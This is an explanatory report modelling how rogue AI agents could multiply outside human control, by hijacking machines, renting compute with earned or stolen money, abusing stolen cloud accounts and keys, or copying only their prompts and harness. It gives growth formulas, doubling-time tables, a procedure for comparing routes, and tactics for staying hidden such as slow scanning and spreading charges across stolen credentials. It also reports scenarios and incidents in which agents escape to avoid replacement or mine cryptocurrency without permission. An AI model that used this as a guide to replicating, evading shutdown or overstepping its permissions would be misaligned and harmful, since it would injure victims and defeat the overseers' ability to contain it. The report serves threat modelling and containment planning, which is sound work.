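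The researchers then tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two that it could exploit for a total of $3,694. Using the model cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

This 6% margin would allow only very slow growth. The researchers also found that the value of the attacks the best models could write had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, while the cost of finding a flaw had fallen, so the margin may be much larger now. But a thief can empty a contract only once, and developers can use the same models to check their code before they publish it. This kind of theft looks more like starting capital than a regular income for thousands of copies.

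The formula depends on an unsupervised agent's average income in a real market over several months, after expenses and failures, and no test has measured this. The results from 2025 suggest a surplus close to zero for most honest work, with better prospects in software. Because the doubling time depends on the difference between income and cost, a population shrinks if its agents earn slightly less than their rent but doubles every three weeks if they earn twice their rent. A single new model could raise income by that much.

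### Agents that pay their own way

An AI that earns enough to pay for its own compute could get started without escaping. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley, suggests that someone might release one to make a profit or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin. The agent could then keep paying for its compute after that person lost interest. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a platform called Conway went online in February 2026, and its developers said they had built an AI that could obtain its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. The agents' abilities were limited at the time.

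Digi24 was reporting on *Sovereign Agents*, a study by Ben Hayum, with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study calls agents "persistent" if they run outside human control while pursuing a limited goal, like those in the summer's incidents, and "sovereign" if they pursue their own survival indefinitely. An agent might become sovereign because someone tells it to survive, because its task never ends, or because it concludes that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task.

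*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, lists the seven abilities that the study considers. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, grow a distributed population, coordinate other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.

An agent whose income only covers its costs (*r* = *c*) could stay hosted for years without ever adding a copy. To grow, it must acquire resources, which requires a surplus and a supplier who will sell it more hardware. Responders have much more time to deal with a rogue AI that breaks even than with one that is growing.

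Hermes quotes the study as saying, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." ITWeb goes further and calls the remaining gap "procurement, not research", because an agent can already buy or set up a source of revenue, a wallet whose keys it controls, compute and a means of replication. These all exist, but a wallet and a payment system do not produce a surplus, and the earnings tests suggest that agents lacked a surplus in 2025.

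A cryptocurrency wallet also gives less protection than ITWeb implies. Nobody can switch the wallet off, but the companies that issue the most widely used dollar-linked tokens can freeze the tokens in it, and they have done this to suspected criminals. An agent could hold Bitcoin instead, but its price fluctuates and the agent would have to find suppliers who accept it.

### Customer checks and payment controls

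Large cloud companies usually start new customers with a low limit on how many powerful GPUs they can rent, often zero for the most expensive chips. They raise the limit on request after reviewing the customer's identity, payment history and stated purpose. Smaller providers and marketplaces vary widely, and some ask for little more than an email address and a prepaid balance.

Most of these checks exist to catch people who won't pay. A customer with a stolen credit card can use a GPU for weeks before the card's owner disputes the charge, leaving the provider with the loss. A rogue agent that earns its money and pays on time may pass these checks. Requiring prepayment also protects the provider against nonpayment, and it slows a rogue population's growth even though it doesn't identify rogue customers. Raising the prepayment from a day to a month lengthens the population's doubling time from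 17 hours to 21 days.

Identity checks can slow growth even when they fail to stop it. If a new copy can start only *L* hours after the population has paid for it, the growth rate *g* is the solution of

*g* = ((*r* − *c*)/*D*) × e^(−*gL*),

and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*. With the earlier prices, this gives:

| | No delay | 3 days' delay | 30 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, one day prepaid | 17 hours | 2 days | 8 days |
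| Renting, one month prepaid | 21 days | 23 days | 37 days |
| Buying a card | 320 days | 323 days | 341 days |

A three-day review nearly triples the doubling time of a population that prepays for compute by the day, but hardly affects one that buys its own GPUs. The review has this effect only if it applies to each increase in capacity. If a customer passes once and can then rent any number of GPUs, the delay comes only at the start. A human accomplice with genuine documents could also pass the review for the agents.

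Providers can also close accounts. If they close a share *q* of them per hour, the growth rate falls from (*r* − *c*)/*D* to (*r* − *c*)/*D* − *q*. The population then grows only if the average copy survives long enough to pay for another one. In the first table, this takes 24 hours with a day's prepayment, 30 days with a month's and 463 days for a purchased card. A provider that takes two weeks to recognise and remove a rogue customer would therefore stop a population that prepays by the month from growing, but one that prepays by the day would have doubled about 20 times in those two weeks if nothing else limited it.

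Governments have become interested in who rents computing power, mainly because of trade and espionage. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. CNAS (2026) notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November. The bureau is responsible for export controls, so its rules are presumably better suited to detecting a Chinese laboratory that rents compute through a front company than a rogue AI that does so through an American front company.

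According to Digi24, *Sovereign Agents* makes eight recommendations, including laws to strengthen identity verification, cybersecurity and payment systems, and an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. It also calls for making people who release sovereign agents liable for the damage the agents cause. Liability might deter a company from launching another platform like Conway, but it would have less effect on an anonymous hobbyist, and no effect if nobody can find the agent's creator.

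### Shortages, deliveries and competition

A population with money may still find no GPUs to rent. When demand is high, cloud companies sell most of their capacity in advance to large customers on long contracts, and the rest becomes expensive or unavailable. A shortage slows a rogue population's growth by raising the rent and by letting providers insist on longer commitments. At $2.35 an hour with three months' prepayment, an income of $3 an hour gives a doubling time of about 225 days, more than ten times as long as in the original example.

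Buyers also had to wait 8 to 11 months for H100s in 2023 and 3 to 4 months in early 2024. A four-month wait lengthens the doubling time for purchased cards from 320 days to about 400. Second-hand cards and gaming PCs arrive within days, but buying thousands of them would raise prices and attract attention.

A GPU shortage would hardly affect a small population, because a few dozen GPUs are nearly always available somewhere at some price. Supply therefore matters more for how large the population can get than for its first doublings.

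Competition for income may limit growth for longer. If an open-weight model can do a job for $3 an hour on hardware that costs $1.50, any company can download the same model and offer the work for $2.50. Others will undercut that, pushing the price towards the cost of running the model. At $1.80 an hour, a population that prepays by the month needs 104 days to double. At $1.50 it stops growing, however good its work is. Legitimate companies also have advantages over a rogue agent, including cheaper hardware on long contracts, a name clients trust and courts to enforce their invoices.

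A rogue population could avoid some of this by starting soon after a new model appears, because prices take time to fall. If it prepays for compute by the day and finds enough work and suppliers, it needs only nine days of good margins to grow from one copy to 10,000. It could also turn to fraud, where it would compete with human criminals using the same downloadable models, but not with lawful companies. As fraud attempts multiply, banks and victims become more careful, and the income from each attempt is likely to fall for both the rogue population and the human criminals.

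The quickest way for a rogue AI to raise its profit margin is to avoid paying for compute, for instance by running on a stolen cloud account until the owner sees the bill.

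## Routes that mix theft and payment

Criminals already run AI on other people's cloud accounts, which is called LLMjacking. A rogue AI that did the same would get data-centre hardware without paying for it or searching the internet for machines with GPUs. It could also use a few GPUs to do the reasoning for many infected devices, spread copies that don't include a model, or sell what it steals and rent servers with the money. Each of these routes changes how fast the AI spreads or what a count of its copies means.

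### Stolen cloud accounts and model-access keys

A model-access key is a password that a program sends with each request to a commercial model. A thief who has one can use that model but gets no hardware for running another. A cloud account with the right permissions is more useful to a rogue AI, because the thief can start GPU servers on it and load any model weights. Most published losses come from requests to commercial models, so they are better evidence of how much thieves can spend before somebody stops them than of how many GPUs they can get.

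MSSP Alert reported on a 2024 attack that left the victim owing $30,000 after three hours. According to Tom's Hardware, a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget was billed $18,000 overnight for 60,000 requests, despite a $1,400 spending cap. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes larger cases handled this year by Mandiant, its incident-response company. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a day, and that some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

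In the most extreme case, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and the victim owed nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per request, which is high even for an agent with a long history. Infor's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) gives the two figures separately, so the bill may cover a longer period.

Investigators tend to publish their worst cases, and a typical loss is probably much smaller. Nobody seems to have published the average time before an account is closed. At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million, so closure plausibly takes from a few hours to a week or two.

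Assuming a large cloud company's list price is $4 per H100 per hour, $100,000 a day would pay for about 1,040 H100s, enough to run 130 copies of GLM-5.2. The account's GPU limit would usually stop a thief long before that. But an intruder in an established company's account can use its payment history, which a new customer lacks, to request a higher limit. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who set up an AI system in a victim's cloud, applied for a higher limit on Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense.

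Growth depends on how quickly the population finds new accounts and how long it keeps them. If each account it holds leads to *a* new ones per day, and an account lasts *L* days on average, then

growth rate = *a* − 1/*L* per day.

Suppose each account leads to another every two days (*a* = 0.5):

| Average life of an account | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 1 day | halves every 1.4 days |
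| 2 days | stays the same size |
| 3 days | doubles every 4.2 days |
| 10 days | doubles every 1.7 days |

No published case gives a value for *a*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that agents running in one victim's cloud compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, but most credentials do not give access to an account that can rent GPUs. Human thieves look for the ones that do. When the security firm Entro Labs planted working Amazon cloud keys on public websites, attackers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, according to GBHackers (2025).

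A rogue AI could make stolen accounts last longer by running up charges on each one more slowly. If an owner reacts when unexplained charges reach $10,000, one server with eight H100s, at the assumed price of $32 an hour, could run for 13 days. A hundred such servers would reach the limit in about three hours. Both use the same amount of computing, but the single server gives the AI almost two weeks to find another account. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes resale services that already spread their use over dozens or hundreds of stolen credentials to avoid raising alarms.

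The maximum number of copies is the number of new accounts per day, times the days each account lasts, times the copies each can hold. With 20 new accounts a day, each lasting three days and holding eight H100s, the total levels off at 480 H100s, enough for 60 copies of GLM-5.2. Holding 10,000 H100s would take more than 400 new accounts a day. The victims don't have to be companies that already use AI, though. In 2024 Sysdig, a cloud-security firm, saw thieves trying to switch on models in stolen accounts, and in several of Mandiant's cases the AI services had been off until the intruder turned them on.

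The account's owner can end the theft by revoking the stolen credentials, or the cloud company can end it by suspending the account. Revoking one key may not be enough, because some intruders have created their own accounts inside the victim's system. But the cloud company has a record of every server the account started, so it can shut them all down together, which nobody can do with a botnet of home devices.

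### A few GPUs that reason for many devices

A router or an old office PC that cannot run a model can send its requests to a GPU machine. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* is designed to work this way, and it moves the requests to another GPU machine if one disappears.

In one example, 10 GPU hosts serve 1,000 weak devices. Each host has one H100 running Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, which leaves about 65 GB of memory for the histories of the agents it serves. At 2 GB per history, each host can serve about 30 agents at once. Each H100 might produce 1,000 tokens per second in total, or about 33 per agent.

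The network then has 1,000 infected devices and 10 sets of weights, but it can run only about 300 agents at a time. The number of agents is a better basis for estimating growth than the number of devices, because a device that is waiting for an answer cannot carry out attacks that require reasoning. The number of sets of weights matters most for containment.

If taking over one more device costs 150,000 tokens, including failed attempts, the 10 hosts can produce enough tokens for 240 new devices an hour. Here is what different removals would do, if the weaknesses that let the agents in remain open:

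| What responders remove | Agents the GPUs can still run | New devices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 240 |
| All 1,000 weak devices | 300 | 240 |
| 5 GPU hosts | 150 | 120 |
| 9 GPU hosts | 30 | 24 |
| All 10 GPU hosts | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning all 1,000 weak devices sets the population back by just over four hours. Removing the 10 GPU hosts, about 1% of the machines, stops all the reasoning immediately. The 1,000 devices stay infected and could still serve as an ordinary botnet, but could no longer work out an attack or repair a failed installation.

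The number of GPUs also determines how fast the network grows. With 10 hosts, the network adds 240 devices an hour whether it has 1,000 devices or 100,000. It takes about four hours to grow from 1,000 to 2,000 and another eight to reach 4,000, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But if one in every hundred newly infected machines has a suitable GPU, the ratio of hosts to devices stays the same and both double about every three hours. These times exclude the search for targets. The network can't have more devices than the agents can reach and break into, or more than 30 agents per GPU host.

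Removal has to be nearly complete, because one surviving host can slowly rebuild the network. It also has to last, because a device that loses its GPU host needs only the address of another, and many model servers are open to anyone. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 of them in 130 countries over 293 days, with a persistent core of 23,000 producing most of the activity. Many are probably home computers running small models, so the number useful here would be much smaller. Sysdig's *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool that used an unprotected server of this kind for its reasoning for about eight and a half hours in June 2026. All the tool's targets were practice machines. Clark notes that the server's owner would have seen an open port and a higher load, but no sign of what the tool was doing.

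The owners of the GPU hosts, or their internet providers, can stop this kind of spread. The hosts may be easier to find than the infected devices, since traffic from many devices leads to a few addresses.

### Copies that leave the model behind

An agent can also copy only its harness, prompt and notes, and send requests to a company-hosted model. In early 2026 people began discussing such agents under the name "personality self-replicators". Their files total 50 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a fiftieth of a second. The rest of the software is free to download, and almost any small server can run it.

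The agent used in the credential thefts that SiliconANGLE describes was roughly of this type. It consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. It handled technical problems without an operator, but a person had set it up, and nothing suggests that it copied itself.

If every copy sets up another every 10 minutes, a single agent becomes about 1,000 in 100 minutes. No route that moves a model's weights is nearly as fast. But someone has to pay for each copy's requests. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 1,000 copies cost $48,000 a day, and a stolen key that allows $100,000 of spending a day would support about 2,100.

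A population that covers its own costs grows according to the reinvestment formula, with a very small up-front cost per copy. Suppose a new copy needs $5 for a cheap server and some credit with the model company, and each copy earns $2.50 an hour and spends $2. The population then doubles in about seven hours. With the same surplus, doubling would take 62 days if each new copy had to prepay $1,080 for a month's GPU rental.

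The growth rate depends on how fast copies can obtain money or keys, and hardly at all on copying itself. The maximum number of copies is the amount they can spend per hour divided by the hourly cost of running one, unless the model company's limits on requests set a lower maximum. These limits can be quite loose. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a theft in May 2026 in which nearly 200,000 requests went through in two minutes before the provider's throttling took effect. That rate would support more than 16,000 agents, each making a request every ten seconds. A limit of 1,000 requests a minute would reduce the number to about 170.

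The company that hosts the model can cut off every copy that depends on it without finding the servers the copies run on. It can close their accounts, block requests that follow a recognisable pattern, or change the model so that it refuses the work. However, a rogue agent's requests may look much like those of a customer's agent, and the copies may use many accounts. One service in Dark Reading's report had 55 keys for DeepSeek alone, plus keys for other companies' models. If 2,000 copies shared those 55 keys equally, closing one key would interrupt about 36 copies until they switched to another.

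When the discussion began, only the best commercial models could keep an agent working unattended for long, so a handful of companies could have shut down nearly all rogue copies. That protection is weaker now because any company with enough GPUs can host GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and sell access to it. A copy cut off by one host can try another. If it got hold of a suitable GPU, it could also download Qwen3.6-27B and run it there, and would then no longer need a provider.

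### Break-ins that pay for rented hardware

A rogue AI can sell stolen access and use the money to rent its own servers. The resale market has grown quickly. Jamie Collier of Google's threat-intelligence group told Infor that his team saw only a few cases of LLMjacking at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem. Some groups specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access.

One resale service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of the best models, according to Help Net Security. Eighteen subscribers would cover a month's rent for an H100 at $1.50 an hour. But selling access this cheaply wastes most of its value. If each subscriber made requests that would cost $2,000 a month at official prices (an invented figure), a theft that cost the victim $1 million would bring in only $30,000, enough to rent 28 H100s for a month. If the thief could instead spend the $1 million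 on GPUs in the victim's account at $4 an hour, it would buy about 350 H100-months.

But the 28 rented GPUs keep running after the victim closes the account. A population might use stolen accounts to start fast, then spend the proceeds on hardware it can keep for longer. It could spend money from ransoms or stolen data the same way.

The effect of theft on growth depends on whether a fixed group of agents or every copy does the stealing. Suppose 100 rented copies earn just enough from ordinary work to cover their costs, and a separate group of agents brings in a steady $30,000 a month from break-ins. That money pays for 28 more copies a month, so the population doubles in about three and a half months and takes another seven to double again. If instead every copy brings in an extra 50 cents an hour from break-ins, the population grows exponentially, doubling every 62 days when copies prepay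 by the month.

The number of victims and the demand for stolen access limit how much a rogue AI can gain this way. Demand does not seem to have run out, since ITmedia and Infor both report that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. A population of rogue AIs that sold too many stolen accounts would push prices down again.

Victims can cut off the income by revoking their keys. The resale service has announced several outages, probably for that reason. But servers rented with earlier proceeds can keep running until the prepaid period ends, up to 30 days later if rent is paid monthly, unless the rental company finds out who its customer is.

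## Deciding which route sets the pace for a given model

The route that adds more copies per day sets the pace. Which route does so depends on the model's size, the number of usable hosts, the model's skill at breaking in, the profit each copy earns, and the system's need to stay hidden.

### A procedure for comparing the routes

1. Work out from the model's size what hardware one copy needs. This gives the rent, *c*, and rules out most machines as hosts.
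2. Estimate the number of usable hosts, *N*. A copy that tries 11 random addresses per second, as Code Red did, needs about 108,600/*N* hours to find one.
3. Divide the time per break-in attempt by the success rate and add the search time. If copies keep trying a host until they get in, the result is the doubling time for compromise. If the success rate is close to zero, this route is closed.
4. Calculate the doubling time for payment, *D* × ln 2 / (*r* − *c*). If a copy earns no more than its rent, this route is closed too.
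5. Compare the doubling times to see which route leads at the start, and the ceilings (*N* for compromise, *M*/*c* for payment) to see which can continue for longer.
6. If the system has to stay hidden, lower the scanning rate to one that nobody would notice and repeat steps 2 to 5.

Step 3 should use the success rate of the model with its refusals removed. Canal told Engadget that there is no robust way yet to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In his company's work with FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, nearly every method available online for removing safeguards worked.

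### The three models compared

The table uses invented numbers of usable hosts, 10,000 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1,000 for GLM-5.2, which needs a server with eight H100s or similar. An attempt by Qwen3.6-27B takes 45 minutes and succeeds 33% of the time, in line with Palisade's tests. An attempt by GLM-5.2 takes 95 minutes because its file is larger, and it succeeds 81% of the time, a rate taken from Opus 4.6.

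On the payment route, an H100 rents for $1.50 an hour, each copy of the two larger models earns twice its rent, and total income cannot exceed $150 million a year (5% of the email fraud losses the FBI recorded in 2025). Each copy runs on its own machine, and nobody removes any copies.

| Model | Route | Doubling time | Ceiling | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Compromise | no growth | – | Break-in skill |
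| Qwen3.5-9B | Payment | no growth | what its starting money can rent | Income per copy |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compromise | 13 hours | 10,000 copies | Usable hosts |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Payment | 21 days (17 hours if prepaid by the day) | 11,400 copies | Total income |
| GLM-5.2 | Compromise | 4.6 days | 1,000 copies | Usable hosts |
| GLM-5.2 | Payment | 21 days (17 hours if prepaid by the day) | 1,400 copies | Total income |

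Qwen3.5-9B could not complete Anthropic's five-step replication test unaided. A model that fails at this is unlikely to earn a steady profit, so the table assumes that it doesn't. Someone else could pay to keep copies of it running, but those copies would not multiply.

For Qwen3.6-27B, compromise is faster than renting, though only narrowly if providers accept payment by the day. For GLM-5.2, the faster route depends on the providers' terms. Compromise is more than four times as fast as renting by the month but less than a sixth as fast as renting by the day.

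For both of the larger models, compromise is faster than monthly prepayment if there are more than about 220 usable hosts, and faster than daily prepayment if there are more than about 7,500. But being faster with only 220 hosts matters little, because growth through compromise stops at 220 copies.

The income assumption is probably the weakest. GLM-5.2 would have to earn $24 an hour around the clock, or $210,000 a year, and the agents tested in 2025 earned far less. If a copy earned only a fifth more than its rent, the number of copies would take five times as long to double by paying for compute.

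### When the lead changes

Suppose a single copy of Qwen3.6-27B starts on the compromise route and pays a month in advance for anything it rents. After about nine days it has 9,000 of the 10,000 hosts, and new ones have become hard to find.

Scanning takes almost no reasoning, so the copies can earn money while they scan. Those on hijacked machines pay no rent and can spend everything they earn on new copies. If each earns $3 an hour, 5,700 of them reach the income limit of $150 million a year. That income covers a month's rent for 380 new copies every day.

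Payment starts adding copies faster than compromise on about the tenth day, when roughly 9,700 hosts are running copies. The number of rented copies keeps rising by 380 a day for about a month, until renewals use up all the income. The population then stops growing at about 21,400 copies, 11,400 of them on rented machines.

This second phase depends on income growing with the population. If the copies could earn only $15 million a year in total, they could rent 1,140 machines, and the population would stop growing soon after the hosts ran out.

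Hijacked machines can also make the payment route viable when it otherwise would not be. A copy that earns 30 cents an hour cannot pay its own rent of $1.50. But 10,000 such copies on hijacked machines earn $3,000 an hour, enough to cover the $1.20 hourly shortfall of about 2,500 rented copies. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining is a poor way to pay for a rented GPU, but it is profitable on a hijacked machine because the owner pays the bills.

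Renting can also set the pace first, with takeovers moving ahead later. If GLM-5.2 could rent by the day, it might approach its ceiling of 1,400 copies in one or two weeks. Those copies could then search for vulnerable servers together and take over most of the 1,000 usable hosts in about another week. However, their scanning would bring complaints to the companies they rent from, and the copies could lose the accounts they depend on.

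### Speed and secrecy

Every time a rogue AI breaks into a machine, the victim may notice something. Renting compute leaves a customer record, but this attracts much less attention as long as the AI pays its bills and nobody complains.

Suppose that one break-in in 100 leads somebody to discover the whole population, compared with one rental in 10,000. These rates are invented, but a large difference seems realistic. For Qwen3.6-27B with monthly prepayment, they give:

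| Size of the population | Compromise: time to reach it | Chance that nobody has noticed | Payment: time to reach it | Chance that nobody has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies | 3.6 days | 37% | 4.5 months | 99% |
| 1,000 copies | 5.5 days | under 0.01% | 7 months | 90% |

An AI that needs to be running next year might prefer to rent compute. Taking over machines to spread quickly makes more sense if its copies can become too numerous to remove in the days between discovery and an effective response.

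An intruder can also break in more quietly, but this takes longer. If Qwen3.6-27B tries one address every four seconds instead of 11 per second, it needs about three weeks to find each host, and spreading by compromise is no faster than renting by the month. A good list of targets would avoid this delay, because the copy would not have to scan.

Monitoring would also slow the spread. O'Reilly says in Futurism that Palisade's test systems were "like soft jelly" and that even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look far less scary. If monitoring protected 9,000 of the 10,000 hosts, the doubling time for Qwen3.6-27B would rise from 13 hours to 4.6 days. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, argues in the same article that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, and that nobody could then shut it down. The two disagree mainly about how many hosts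 ordinary defences would leave usable.

The population of copies could become harder to detect even if none of them had survival as a goal. *Adaptive agentic worms are here* points out that self-replication, heritable variation and selection pressure together produce natural selection, and suggests that AI agents that keep learning could have all three. If responders remove the conspicuous copies first, the survivors will tend to be those that scan slowly, pay on time and pass on notes on how to do the same. The essay also notes that big companies would quickly notice a hundred attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but that agents could use stolen compute to steal much more.

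### Amodei's botnet forecast

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what might follow the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

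The growth rate does not rule this out. Going from one machine to two billion takes 31 doublings, which would take 17 days at 13 hours each. The obstacle is the number of usable hosts, which would have to rise from the assumed 10,000 to two billion within a year if every machine in the botnet had to run Qwen3.6-27B.

The forecast is less implausible if most of the machines run only a small program. Bailey told Engadget that a real AI botnet might work like a dropper, which is malware that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each device would take instructions from elsewhere in the network, perhaps from shared GPU hosts. The botnet's size would then depend on how many devices the agents can break into, regardless of how much memory each one has. Kimwolf's human operators reached about two million devices, and agents that find new flaws on their own might reach many more.

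So Amodei's forecast depends mostly on how skilled a model is at breaking into machines, and on how many additional machines that skill would let it take over. A persistent botnet would also need a model running outside its developer's control, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have.

Several security specialists rejected the forecast within days. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of iVerify calls a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel objects that forecasters can invent any number of such scenarios if they don't have to show their reasoning. His objection is fair because Amodei gave few specifics.

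But Dhamani also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. An attacker doesn't need most of the internet to disrupt it, so Amodei could be roughly right about the damage even if he is wrong about "the entire internet". Mirai never had more than about 600,000 devices, but in 2016 criminals used it in an attack that hit Dyn, a company whose servers translate website names into addresses. Many users in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal and Reddit. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

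There is no sign yet that the forecast is coming true early. In November, after failures at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. Investigators instead traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

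### The 2024 debate about GPU supply

In 2024, the argument was mostly about compute. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. He considered open-source models a severe threat.

In that year's forum debate, one participant argued that it is hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. The participant also argued that agents become easier to detect and shut down as they do more work. Others replied that agents could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, set up sham start-ups, and split into hundreds of independent cells. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check.

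Even the participant who made the most detailed case that rogue AIs could survive did not expect them to get a large share of the world's GPUs. This participant thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as controls on new chips tightened, but that they might still be difficult to eliminate. METR came to a similar view of hidden clusters later that year.

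The table is consistent with both parts of this view, since the assumed income pays for only 11,400 H100s, a tiny share of the world's supply.

Controls matter more for their effect on the margin and the up-front cost, which determine the growth rate. Who is right about detection depends on how long the average account stays open.

### Hacked servers or rented ones in the AI 2027 scenarios

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models. In a variation called the Rogue Replication Timeline, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after the release of capable open models and number about 100,000 by November. About 70% work to earn money, 20% are for cyberwarfare, and the rest have destructive or miscellaneous goals. After a stronger model, Agent-2, leaks in 2027, the population grows to about a million.

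Growing from one copy to 100,000 in five months means doubling about every nine days. That rate is between the table's rates for compromising machines and for renting compute by the month, so it is not absurd. But November 2026 has passed without any public report of such a population.

Running as many copies as the scenario describes would also take a lot of money or a lot of hosts. Renting one H100 for each of 100,000 copies would cost $1.3 billion a year, almost nine times the income assumed in the table. The 70,000 copies that work for income would each have to earn about $2.14 an hour to cover the rent for all 100,000. Rent for a million copies would be $13 billion a year.

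Hacking servers would avoid the cost of renting them. Readers of the scenarios have discussed versions in which copies of Agent-2 break into about 0.1% of the world's servers, and others in which the copies buy compute with money from ransomware. If there are 100 million servers (a rough guess), 0.1% is 100,000. Only a small share of those would have a suitable GPU. Writers who prefer hacked servers are assuming a large *N*, while those who prefer bought compute are assuming a large *M*.

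*What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several such stories and their assumptions, without trying to identify the most plausible one. In its author's timeline, uncontrolled replication begins in mid-2026, and Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer model. A model as capable as Agent-4 might find flaws that nobody else knows about, so it could have many more usable hosts than GLM-5.2.

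### Why many security experts worry more about criminals

Most outside experts who commented on Palisade's experiments consider people with AI tools a more immediate danger than self-replicating AI. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that he expects attackers to use agents to speed up familiar methods, and that self-replication is probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

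The table supports him on this. Ten thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B would be a small botnet by criminal standards, and a criminal gains little by making every infected machine run a model. A criminal can instead use AI to help write an ordinary worm. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif used AI models to help build one that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. A worm like that doesn't have to carry a model, so it can run on machines that don't have enough memory for one.

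But criminals could also start a rogue population. They could supply the first month's rent, genuine identity documents and a list of vulnerable machines, which would shorten the early doubling times. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some malicious users switched to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. If a criminal sets up agents on such a model and then loses control of them, the expected crime would itself have started the rogue population.

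Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, while an AI swarm needs either a commercial model, which the provider can cut off, or an open one, which requires the attacker to pay for compute. He calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This is a good objection for rented hardware, but the owner of a hijacked GPU pays for its use, so the limit there is the number of such GPUs that the agents can find.

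Watkins also says that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Size is certainly a serious barrier to taking over machines, but renting them makes it a question of money. According to a rough calculation in the 2024 debate, a 10-terabyte model could probably run across 20 servers with eight H100s each, connected by ordinary data-centre internet links. At $1.50 per GPU per hour, the servers would cost $240 an hour, or $172,800 for the first month. If they generated 15,000 tokens per second in total, they could serve 300 agents at 50 tokens per second each, for 80 cents an hour per agent. The hard parts would be stealing the weights and raising the first month's rent.

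### If small models become capable

Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 around the end of 2026. Raising Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33% to 81% would shorten its doubling time only from 13 hours to 12. Greater skill would matter more if it also let the model break into machines that it currently can't.

A 9-billion-parameter model as capable as GLM-5.2 would make a much bigger difference, because it would fit on a typical gaming card. Suppose there were 100,000 usable hosts, each attempt took 45 minutes, sending the weights took another half hour, and 81% of attempts succeeded. The number of copies would double every 2.6 hours, and the model would take over 90,000 machines in a little more than two days.

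Spread through paid compute would not speed up in the same way. If a suitable card rented for 20 cents an hour, $150 million a year would support about 86,000 copies instead of 11,400. But if each copy earned twice its rent and had to prepay monthly, the population would still take 21 days to double, and competition might reduce the copies' profit. Capable small models would therefore raise the limit on the number of copies for both routes and make compromise the faster route in more cases.

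They would also weaken the objections about size and GPU supply. Controls on data-centre chips would do little about gaming cards that people already own. The number of usable hosts would matter more than any other input, and owners and manufacturers can reduce it. Bailey told Engadget that even misbehaving agents "are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices, and he recommends patching, isolation and good passwords. If these measures cut the number of usable hosts from 100,000 to 10,000, the small model's doubling time would rise from 2.6 hours to about 12 hours.

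## From growth rate to the time available for containment

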